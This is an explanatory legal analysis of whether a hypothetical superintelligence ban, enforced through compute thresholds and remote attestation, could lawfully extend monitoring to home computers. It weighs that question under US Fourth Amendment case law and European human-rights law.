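# Constitutional and human-rights limits on compulsory monitoring of personal computers

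## Why might a superintelligence ban reach computers in private homes?

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans. Its supporters fear that people could not control such a system, and some think it could cause human extinction. No country has adopted such a ban, but several drafts exist, and the most detailed works mainly by limiting computing power. Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months, and a government can find and count chips far more easily than it can control ideas.

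The approach puts nearly all the burden on data centres. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. If this continued under a ban, the hardware a government would need to watch would shrink to a few racks and eventually to something that fits in a spare room. To keep the ban effective, the government would then have to consider computers in private homes, where the law protects people most strongly against the state. In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In Europe, the main protections are Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers private life, the home and correspondence, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (EU).

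### How a limit on computing power works

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a detailed draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It measures the computation used in an AI training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Signatories would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

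These limits are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both exceed the prohibited threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also mentions a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which means further training of an existing model. This limit may matter more for private owners, since a hobbyist is much more likely to adapt a downloaded model than to train one from scratch.

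An outsider cannot easily see how many operations a computer has performed, so the draft also regulates the machines. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory would own.

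An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, sixteen of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore carry out a training run that requires approval, but it would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

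To find larger clusters, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. MIRI says it chose the thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. It estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s equals between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs.

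The website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a stricter limit of about eight advanced AI chips. Its page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* concedes that something would be lost if individuals could not own more than that without monitoring, but replies that nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000 anyway. Almost no household today would exceed either limit.

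### How the limit erodes

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same assurance about what people can build, officials must lower the size at which they start monitoring clusters at the same rate. The table starts from the draft's limit and uses MIRI's ratio to convert each figure into a number of ordinary PCs.

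| Years after the limit takes effect | Equivalent cluster, in H100-equivalents | Equivalent in ordinary PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 48 to 160 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 16 to 53 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 to 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 or 2 |

On these figures, a single PC would match the original cluster after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Enthusiasts with several high-end graphics cards would reach that level sooner, so an enforcement agency would first take an interest in a small and unusual group of homes.

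The calculation assumes that the historical average would continue under a ban that also restricts AI research, although such restrictions are meant to slow the trend. It also treats all arithmetic as interchangeable, although a home machine has much less memory than a data-centre cluster and a home internet connection is a poor substitute for the links between data-centre chips. Both assumptions may make the dates too early, but the calculation also ignores improvements in consumer hardware, which would bring the dates forward. Scher and colleagues set their limits conservatively because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The table therefore gives the date at which officials would have to look at home computers to preserve the original safety margin. The date at which somebody could build a superintelligence at home might be much later, or might never come.

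The rate at which the necessary computation falls matters more than any of these details. If it halves each year, then after four years one H100-equivalent will be enough for work that needs sixteen today. If it falls threefold each year, that takes two and a half years, and if it falls fivefold, less than two. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A second jump of that size would take the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 2.2 with little warning.

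More recent evidence suggests that the threefold figure may now be too low. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Its estimate measures capability growth from all causes, so it cannot simply replace the threefold figure. But if the computation needed were also falling twice as fast, at ninefold a year, the requirement would drop from sixteen H100-equivalents to one in about fifteen months.

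A ban on training would not necessarily stop the erosion either. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people could study how existing language models work and use what they learn to invent more efficient algorithms.

Scher and colleagues, who designed the draft, do not want to extend monitoring to computers in people's homes. They write that if the trend continues, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centres would then be insufficient. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so." They see the prospect of dangerous consumer computers as a reason to act early and to restrict research.

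The draft agreement's technical body could still lower the limits far enough to cover home computers. It could revise most definitions, including the FLOP thresholds, unless a member of the governing council vetoed the change, and its director could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to thirty days before needing the council's approval. A lower threshold would not by itself give any official the power to examine a home computer, because the agreement binds states, and each state would have to create that power in its domestic law.

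### What legislators have proposed so far

None of the leading proposals, as their sponsors describe them, requires monitoring home computers. Senator Bernie Sanders (an independent from Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (a Democrat from Texas) introduced the most prominent one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

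The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The pause threshold is ten times MIRI's prohibited line and well beyond any home computer.

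*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, says the new agency would monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the ban or the pause, or try to get round them, would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The summary does not mention private computers. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to hold the leading AI companies to their promises to pause.

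One provision could nevertheless affect private owners. Reason quotes the bill as barring anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that the leading companies' current models already qualify by the sponsors' own account. If a downloadable model also qualified, someone who kept a copy at home might be committing an offence. Police investigate possession offences with tips, informants and search warrants, so a ban could lead officers to a particular home computer without any general monitoring scheme.

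A bill from the previous year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, refers more directly to monitoring. Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, reports that the bill calls for a plan with proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs. Legisletter reads this as a sign of future scrutiny for companies that supply computing power. A later plan could interpret "hardware" broadly enough to include home computers, but the bill asks only for proposals. A future legislature might want compulsory monitoring of homes if the erosion continued.

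### Four measures and what they reveal

Such a legislature could choose among measures that differ greatly in how much they expose. Four of them cover most of the range:

1. A record of who buys a powerful chip. The seller notes the buyer's identity and either sends the record to an authority or keeps it available. The state learns a name, an address, a product, a quantity and a date, and nothing about what the buyer does with the chip. The record goes stale if the owner sells the chip privately. MIRI's draft already provides for tracking sales of advanced AI chips.

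2. A yes-or-no attestation. The computer's hardware sends a signed message that shows only whether the machine complies with the ban. In the ideal version the state learns that single fact about a known machine.

3. A workload log sent to an authority. The machine records what its processors have been doing: when they were busy, how many operations they performed, how much memory they used, perhaps which programs ran. Even a sparse log shows when somebody is usually at home and awake. A detailed one may show whether the owner was playing games, editing video or training a model.

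4. Inspection of the machine. An official examines the computer, in the home or over a network. Depending on the limits of the inspection, the state may see anything on it, including letters, photographs, medical and financial papers, and browsing history.

The second measure depends on a technique called remote attestation. The manufacturer places a secret key inside a chip. When the computer starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of each important piece of software before running it, and stores the fingerprints where later software cannot alter them. A distant party, the verifier, sends a fresh random number. The chip uses its key to sign that number together with the fingerprints, and the verifier checks the signature, which shows that a genuine chip produced the message. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. Finally, the verifier compares the fingerprints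 with a list of approved software.

Ordinary remote attestation reveals what software or settings a machine is running. For the authority to receive only a yes or a no, the software or settings must be checked beforehand, either inside the computer or by an intermediary that passes on only the result. Even then, a message shows that the machine exists and is switched on, and usually discloses its network address. Cryptographers have devised ways for a chip to prove that it is genuine without identifying itself, but complete anonymity would defeat the purpose, because an enforcement agency would want to know which machine had answered "no" and which had stopped answering.

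Detecting a forbidden training run is a harder technical problem. Many computers can already attest to their software, but a list of approved software does not show whether a given calculation is part of such a run. The hardware would have to count operations reliably, or distinguish AI training from games and other heavy uses of the same chip, and it would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access and unlimited time. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that remote attestation and similar techniques were at an early stage. They also noted that owners could decline to update a chip's firmware (its built-in software) if the authorities did not know where the chip was. The yes-or-no attestation would therefore probably have to be combined with the purchase record, and a court would have to consider the two together.

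### Who decides whether the measures are lawful

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether a law or an official act complies with a higher legal norm, such as a constitution. A challenger can attack a law as a whole, which US lawyers call a facial challenge, or attack one application of it, which they call an as-applied challenge.

Suppose a statute authorised all four measures, and officials used it to inspect an owner's computer without any ground for suspicion. The owner could argue that the inspection was unconstitutional. If she won, the judgment would help others in her position, but the rest of the statute could continue to operate. Removing the inspection power altogether would be harder, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that a facial challenge generally fails if the law would be valid in any set of circumstances. Courts can also sever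 a statute, striking out one power and leaving the others, so the purchase record might survive a judgment that ended the inspections.

In the United States, any state or federal court can apply the Fourth Amendment in a case before it, and the Supreme Court's interpretation is final. Courts can refuse to apply an unconstitutional law and order officials to stop enforcing it.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. National courts apply it first. A person who has used up the national remedies can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether the state has violated the Convention. The court usually examines what happened to the applicant, but it sometimes reviews secret surveillance laws more generally, because people who don't know the state is watching them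 cannot easily prove it. The court cannot annul a national statute, but its judgments bind the state concerned, which has to decide how to correct the violation.

The EU Charter applies more narrowly than the Convention, but its court has more power. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and binds the 27 member states only when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg can declare an EU law invalid, and when it answers a question from a national court, that court must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. Which European court mattered more would therefore depend partly on whether the EU or a member state enacted the ban. An EU regulation that ordered chip makers to build in attestation would come under the Charter. A purely national scheme would come under the Convention, and under the Charter only to the extent that it touched matters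 EU law already governs, such as data protection or the privacy of electronic communications.

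## Is a compulsory report from a computer a "search" under the Fourth Amendment?

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A court hearing a Fourth Amendment challenge first decides whether officials carried out a search or seizure and, if they did, whether they acted reasonably. In a criminal investigation, that usually means they needed a warrant, which is a judge's prior authorisation, based on probable cause and naming what officers may search. If there was no search or seizure, the Amendment would not stop officials from doing the same thing to everyone, every day, without suspecting anyone.

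A government that wanted to require reports from home computers would therefore gain a great deal from a ruling that such a report is not a search. The ordinary meaning of "search" is a poor guide to how a court would rule. The Supreme Court has held that police do not search a suspect when they obtain his cheques from his bank, but that they do conduct a search when they point a heat sensor at his house from the street.

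### Two tests for a search

The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), sets out two tests for a search, either of which is enough. Officials carry out a search if they obtain information by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable.

Under the older property test, the Supreme Court held in 1928 that agents who tapped telephone wires in the street had not conducted a search, because they had not entered a house or office. The Court stopped requiring a physical intrusion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where agents had attached a listening device to a public telephone booth. The caller had shut the door and could reasonably expect that nobody was listening, so the agents had conducted a search even though they had not trespassed on his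 property.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court made clear that *Katz* had added to the property test without replacing it. A day after their warrant expired, agents attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a Jeep that a suspected drug dealer drove, and they tracked the Jeep for 28 days. The government argued that anyone can see the underside of a car and its movements on public roads. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, replied that this did not matter because the government had physically occupied private property to obtain information.

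Two other decisions bear directly on a computer at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents used a thermal imager to look for heat from marijuana lamps inside a house. The Court held that this was a search, even though the device showed only crude patches of warmth, because every detail of a home is private. It limited the rule to devices that the general public does not use, and a government might invoke that limit because companies already use remote attestation. Police may look through an arrested person's handbag without a warrant, but in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Court held that they need one to look through the person's phone, because a phone holds so much personal information. A desktop computer usually holds at least as much.

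### *Chatrie* and information held by companies

For decades the government could avoid both tests most easily by getting information from a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a customer could not object when investigators obtained his cheques and deposit slips from his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it applied the same rule to the numbers a man had dialled from his telephone. The Court reasoned that both men had voluntarily given the information to a business and had taken the risk that the business would pass it on. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, would remove protection from most of what people do online if applied literally.

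The Court refused to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from his mobile-phone companies. The Court held that such records expose far more of a person's life than a list of dialled numbers, and that nobody really chooses to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it connects to the network. It ruled that obtaining seven days or more of these records is a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

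The Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage revealed little except that the robber seemed to be talking on a mobile phone. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within a 150-metre radius of the building. Google could do this because more than 500 million people had switched on its Location History feature, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes to within 20 metres. Google first gave the police an hour of data on 19 unnamed users. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. They then chose three, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

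The lower courts disagreed. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A majority of a three-judge appeal panel then held that the police had not carried out a search. When the full appeal court reheard the case, the judges split seven to seven on that question.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a five-justice majority that included Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson, held that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of location data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that the amount of information makes no difference in any case. Borrowing an example from *Kyllo*, she noted that an officer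 who barely opens a front door and sees only the rug in the hall has still searched the house. A short extract also does little to limit the state's power when officials can choose the hours they want from a complete record.

The Supreme Court also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. The government pointed out that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, had warned some that their devices would not work correctly without it, and had not told them how often or how precisely it would record their location. She added that almost everything people do on a phone involves switching on a service and sending data to a company, and that they do not lose their rights "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location records to emails,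 photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked instead whether the data were among Chatrie's "effects", meaning his personal property, and concluded that they were, because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete them, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access. On this view, Chatrie still owned the data Google held, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car. The government therefore searched his property when it made Google go through the data, and again when officers examined the results.

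Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought the Court should not have decided the case, because the good-faith rule would almost certainly make the evidence admissible anyway and because Google had already changed its system. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. On the merits, Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine, since the extract was short, centred on a public place and came from an optional service. He also rejected the property theory, arguing that a person may own a diary but not the historical facts about where he was. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of the dissent that applied *Carpenter* and the earlier cases, but did not object to the decision to hear the case. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part objecting to that decision.

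The majority left the appeal court to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether each of the three steps rested on probable cause and whether the warrant described precisely enough what the police could take. That court can also reconsider whether the good-faith rule allows the evidence to be used. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge.

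The holding covers location data, and lawyers disagree about how far its reasoning extends. *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, points out that the Court did not explain when a person has "truly shared" information with a company. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law, goes further and argues that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The most useful part for home computers is the Court's refusal to weigh how much officials learned, because it means a government could not defend a compulsory report merely by keeping it short.

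### Is a check that reveals only illegality a search?

The yes-or-no attestation has a better defence. Nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a crime, so a check that can reveal only a crime does not intrude on anything the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *United States v. Place* (1983), where it said that a trained dog's sniff of a traveller's luggage is not a search because it discloses only whether drugs are present. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), it said the same of a chemical test that showed whether a white powder was cocaine.

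In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the argument to a driver whom the police had stopped for speeding and did not suspect of anything else. While one officer wrote a warning ticket, another walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, and the officers opened it and found marijuana. Six justices held that a sniff during a lawful stop does not violate the Fourth Amendment if it reveals only a substance that nobody has a right to possess.

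Like an ideal drug-sniffing dog, an ideal attestation would alert the authority to a machine only if its owner was breaking the ban, and would reveal nothing about the owner's letters, photographs or games. If courts extended *Caballes* this far, the state could check every computer in the country daily without a warrant. Justice David Souter warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning would similarly permit indiscriminate dog sweeps of parked cars and of pedestrians on the pavement.

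Souter objected mainly that dogs make mistakes. A study that Illinois itself had cited found false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of artificial tests, depending on the length of the search. The majority replied that the trial record contained no evidence of such errors, and that the driver had not shown how a false alert by itself would reveal anything private.

Errors would matter more in a national scheme. Suppose that 100 million home computers reported once a month, and that one compliant machine in 10,000 wrongly answered "no" because of a faulty chip or a failed update. The authority would receive about 10,000 false alarms a month. If 100 owners were breaking the ban and the system caught them all, about 99% of the alarms would concern innocent people. In *Caballes*, the dog's alert gave the officers probable cause to open the trunk. An alarm that is correct only 1% of the time could hardly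 justify searching a computer, and officials would need another way to find out which owners were innocent.

A "no" also might not indicate a crime, since the owner may have installed an unusual operating system or altered the firmware for a harmless reason. A legislature could change that by making it an offence to run a computer in any unapproved state. *Jacobsen* gives that approach some support, because the Court there relied on Congress's decision to treat private possession of cocaine as illegitimate. But a legislature could use the same method for almost anything people do at home. It could, for example, set a maximum indoor temperature and require thermostats to report households that exceeded it. After *Kyllo*, the Court seems unlikely to allow this.

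The "yes" answers are also a problem, because each one shows that a particular machine is switched on. A drug dog can stay silent when it finds nothing, but compliant computers would have to answer regularly, since an owner could otherwise defeat the scheme by blocking the message. The Supreme Court in *Caballes* distinguished *Kyllo* because the thermal imager could detect lawful activity, such as the hour at which someone takes a bath. A fixed reporting schedule and an intermediary that removes the network address would reduce what the answers reveal but not eliminate it.

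The place being searched also matters. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto the front porch of a house. The dog could reveal only the presence of drugs, yet the Court held by five votes to four that this was a search. Scalia, writing for the majority, relied on property rights. He reasoned that visitors have an implied licence to walk up and knock, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would also have found a violation of privacy and compared the dog to the thermal imager in *Kyllo*. Roberts joined Alito's dissent, so it is unclear whether today's Court would accept Kagan's view. Still, the Supreme Court has never used the illegality-only argument to approve a check on the inside of a home.

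### Code that runs on the owner's property

An attestation doesn't require an officer to approach the home, but it does require software to run on the owner's processor. It is unsettled whether running that software is a physical intrusion. Scalia wrote in *Jones* that cases involving only the transmission of electronic signals, without a trespass, remain subject to the privacy test. An owner could answer that code she cannot remove is more than a signal, because it takes up storage and uses her processor and electricity to inform the state about her.

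State law would help the computer's owner. Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie* that Virginia treats computer data as property and that altering or copying it without authority can be "computer trespass". Texas and Georgia have similar laws. These statutes do not bind a legislature that authorises monitoring, but they show that American law treats unwanted interference with a computer as a kind of trespass.

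The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit considered a close parallel in *United States v. Horton* (2017). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had taken over a website that distributed child abuse images and used it to send code to visitors' computers. The code made each computer report its network address and a few other details. The court held that this was a search because, even if users had no protected interest in the address, they had one in the contents of their computers, from which the code retrieved it. The same reasoning would cover code that examines a computer's software or settings and sends back a single word.

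The date of installation may also matter. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a container with its owner's consent before a suspect bought it. The Supreme Court explained in *Jones* that Karo had accepted the container "beeper and all" and could not object to the beeper's presence. Someone who bought a new computer with attestation hardware inside would be in a similar position. Someone who received the function later, through a compulsory update, would be closer to Jones.

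Even for new machines, *Karo* supports the government only in part. The Court also held that agents carried out a search when they monitored the beeper inside a private house, because they could then tell whether an object was there at a given time. Karo did not know about the beeper, so a government could argue that his case differs from that of people who knowingly buy an attesting computer and thereby agree to its reports, but this argument is weak if the law bans the sale of any other kind of computer.

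### When a company collects the report

A legislature might let the company that makes the chip or the operating system collect the data. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a company may look through its customers' data in ways the police may not, and officials may generally repeat a search the company has already done. But the Amendment also applies to a company's search if the company acts as an instrument or agent of the state.

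In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines this question for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. She finds that the Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company conducting a search acts as the government's agent, and that the lower courts use several. Three federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government. Two others treat the company as an agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely enough.

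Most of the case law concerns images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. Many look anyway, by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank-records case, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it did this, because no statute compelled the comparison. Courts have required little proof of a private motive. Lu cites a case in which the court accepted Facebook's unsupported statement that it had an independent business purpose.

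A law ordering manufacturers to collect attestations would compel them to do what Google did voluntarily, so they would almost certainly be acting for the state. A government could avoid this by requiring less. Lu discusses a 2024 draft rule from the US Department of Commerce that would have required cloud providers to report certain foreign customers' training runs. She thinks the rule would not have made the providers government agents, because it covered only runs the providers already knew about.

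A ban could use that model for home computers. Some games companies already use attestation to catch cheats, and a law could require companies to report any violation of the ban that they happened to discover. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would then favour the government. But coverage would be poor, because a company could avoid the duty to report by no longer checking.

A government could not avoid the Fourth Amendment simply by sending the reports to a private body. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the nonprofit that receives the companies' reports, was a government entity or agent. Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. The centre went beyond what AOL had done by opening the email and viewing all four.

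Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open files that an automatic system has flagged. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had flagged several files that no employee had looked at. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer who opened them without a warrant conducted a new search. The Sixth Circuit had ruled the opposite way in *Miller* because it considered the fingerprint matching so reliable that the officer learned nothing new. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, an official who received a "no" from a company and then opened the underlying log would probably need a warrant.

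Companies might try to avoid the issue by putting consent into their terms of service. Lu reports that courts are divided on this too. A federal trial court held in 2020 that a OneDrive user had consented to scanning by accepting Microsoft's terms, while the Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that an internet provider's right of access did not end its customers' privacy in their emails. But consent has to be voluntary, and a buyer would have no real opportunity to refuse if the law required the same clause in every licence.

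### Usage metrics and content

Lu's main distinction is between usage metrics and content. Usage metrics record how much computing power a customer bought, when it ran and for how long. Cloud providers collect them for billing and management, so she thinks they resemble dialled telephone numbers and probably fall under the third-party doctrine. Content includes training data, models and anything else the customer stores. Lu argues that it keeps its protection, especially when the customer has encrypted it. (She also argues that forcing providers to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment's rule against compelled speech.)

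Legal scholars disagree about whether encryption can create a reasonable expectation of privacy. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it cannot, because encrypting is like writing in code or in a foreign language, which the law has not traditionally protected. Lu sides with critics who compare an encryption key to the key of a locked container. The dispute matters less for a home computer, whose owner can rely on the Fourth Amendment's protection of houses.

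Under Lu's distinction, a workload log limited to operating hours and operation counts would consist of metrics, and a cloud customer probably could not object to it. A home computer's owner has a stronger objection. A cloud provider has to measure the use of its machines to bill for it, but normally nobody but the owner could hold a complete record of a home computer's work. The state would have to require that the computer create one and send it out. The third-party doctrine applies to people who have voluntarily given information to someone else, and this owner has not. Similarly, once Google moved Location History onto users' devices, it no longer had those records to hand over.

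Data from inside a house also receive more protection. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, carried out a search when it collected electricity readings from homes every fifteen minutes, but that the search was reasonable. A processor log would reveal more than those readings.

The government could reply that Smith made his calls from home and still lost. It could also demand the diagnostic data that many operating systems already send to their makers, instead of requiring a new log. Lu's argument would then apply more directly, since a company would hold the records for its own purposes. Her article appeared before *Chatrie*, and the outcome would now depend on whether courts extended Kagan's remarks about the ordinary use of phones to the ordinary use of computers.

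### How the four measures would fare

A record of who buys a powerful chip is probably not a search of the buyer. The seller is a party to the sale and keeps the record for its own purposes, as the bank did in 1976. Alito wrote in *Chatrie* that a person's Amazon purchase history falls squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he worried that the majority's reasoning might eventually be extended to protect it. But the majority did not overrule the bank-records case, and a single entry about one product reveals far less than a chronicle of someone's life. Gorsuch's approach would not obviously help the buyer either, because the buyer cannot edit or delete the seller's records. The answer could change if the authority collected people's entire purchase histories to find the chip purchases.

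Inspecting the computer is a search on any view. If an official enters the home to examine it, the entry meets the property test. If an official reads its files over a network, that invades the privacy that the Court recognised in *Riley*. The government could argue only that the search was reasonable.

A workload log sent to an authority is almost certainly a search as well. It would give officials a continuing account of lawful activity inside a home, so the government could not argue that it reveals only illegal activity. The government would have a stronger case if the log stayed sealed on the machine until a judge authorised someone to read it. The Court held in *Karo* that an unmonitored beeper did not invade anyone's privacy, because it conveyed no information. By the same reasoning, a sealed log in a newly bought computer might not involve a search until an official opened it, and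 a warrant would then justify the search.

The yes-or-no attestation is the closest case. If the state added it to existing computers through a compulsory update, a court would probably find a search, since the government would be putting code on private property to obtain information from inside a home. The government would have a better chance if the function came built into new chips, the machine reported rarely and on a fixed schedule, and an intermediary removed the network address. A court would still more likely find a search, because the attestation has to report on lawful machines as well as unlawful ones, and five justices have now said that the small amount of information does not matter in deciding whether a search occurred. However, *Caballes* remains good law, and a court might decide that such a message exposes nothing legitimate. If the court did find a search, the amount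 of information would matter when it asked whether the search was reasonable, and some reasonable searches require neither a warrant nor any suspicion of the person searched.

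## When may the government check computers without suspecting their owners?

If a court decides that a compulsory report from a computer is a search, the government can still argue that the search is reasonable. An ordinary criminal warrant would not help, because the scheme would exist to find the few owners breaking a ban among millions who were not, and officials would not know whom to suspect until they received the reports.

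American officials sometimes search without suspecting anyone, as when they screen airline passengers, inspect mines or check blocks of flats for faulty wiring. But in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court majority repeated that a search without a judge's prior approval is unreasonable unless it falls within one of a few established exceptions. A government that wanted to check computers generally would need one of those exceptions or a much broader warrant than usual.

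### Warrants for a whole area

The leading case on homes is *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit asked to enter the premises where Roland Camara lived. Camara repeatedly refused to admit anyone without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to refuse. It overruled a 1959 decision that had upheld a Baltimore man's fine for keeping a health inspector out of his house.

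The justices then made the warrant easy to obtain. A judge may issue one without information about a fault in the particular home, as long as the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and the home meets them. The standards can be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

Some of the Court's reasons for relaxing the usual standard apply to computers better than others do. Cities had long inspected housing and the public had accepted it, but no American government has a tradition of checking home computers. Inspectors could not find dangerous wiring without going inside, and officials would similarly struggle to detect a training run from outside. Finally, housing inspections were impersonal and did not aim to uncover crimes. A yes-or-no attestation is also impersonal, but the sponsors of the leading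 US bill want to imprison people who break the ban.

An agency could still rely on *Camara* and ask a judge each year for a warrant to check every machine above a stated computing capacity in a given district. A warrant that covered millions of homes would remind many judges of the writs of assistance, which let British customs officers in colonial America search wherever they liked. Anger at those writs helped bring about the Fourth Amendment. The government would answer that the writs were objectionable because each officer chose his own targets, and that officials would have no such choice if every machine were checked automatically.

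### Closely regulated industries

Officials can inspect some businesses without even an area warrant. New York required people who dismantled vehicles to hold a licence and keep a record of their stock, and it let police inspect their yards during business hours. In 1982 officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. He had neither the licence nor the record, so they looked round the yard, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection in *New York v. Burger* (1987). It reasoned that people who enter a heavily regulated trade know that the state will supervise them and can therefore expect less privacy at work.

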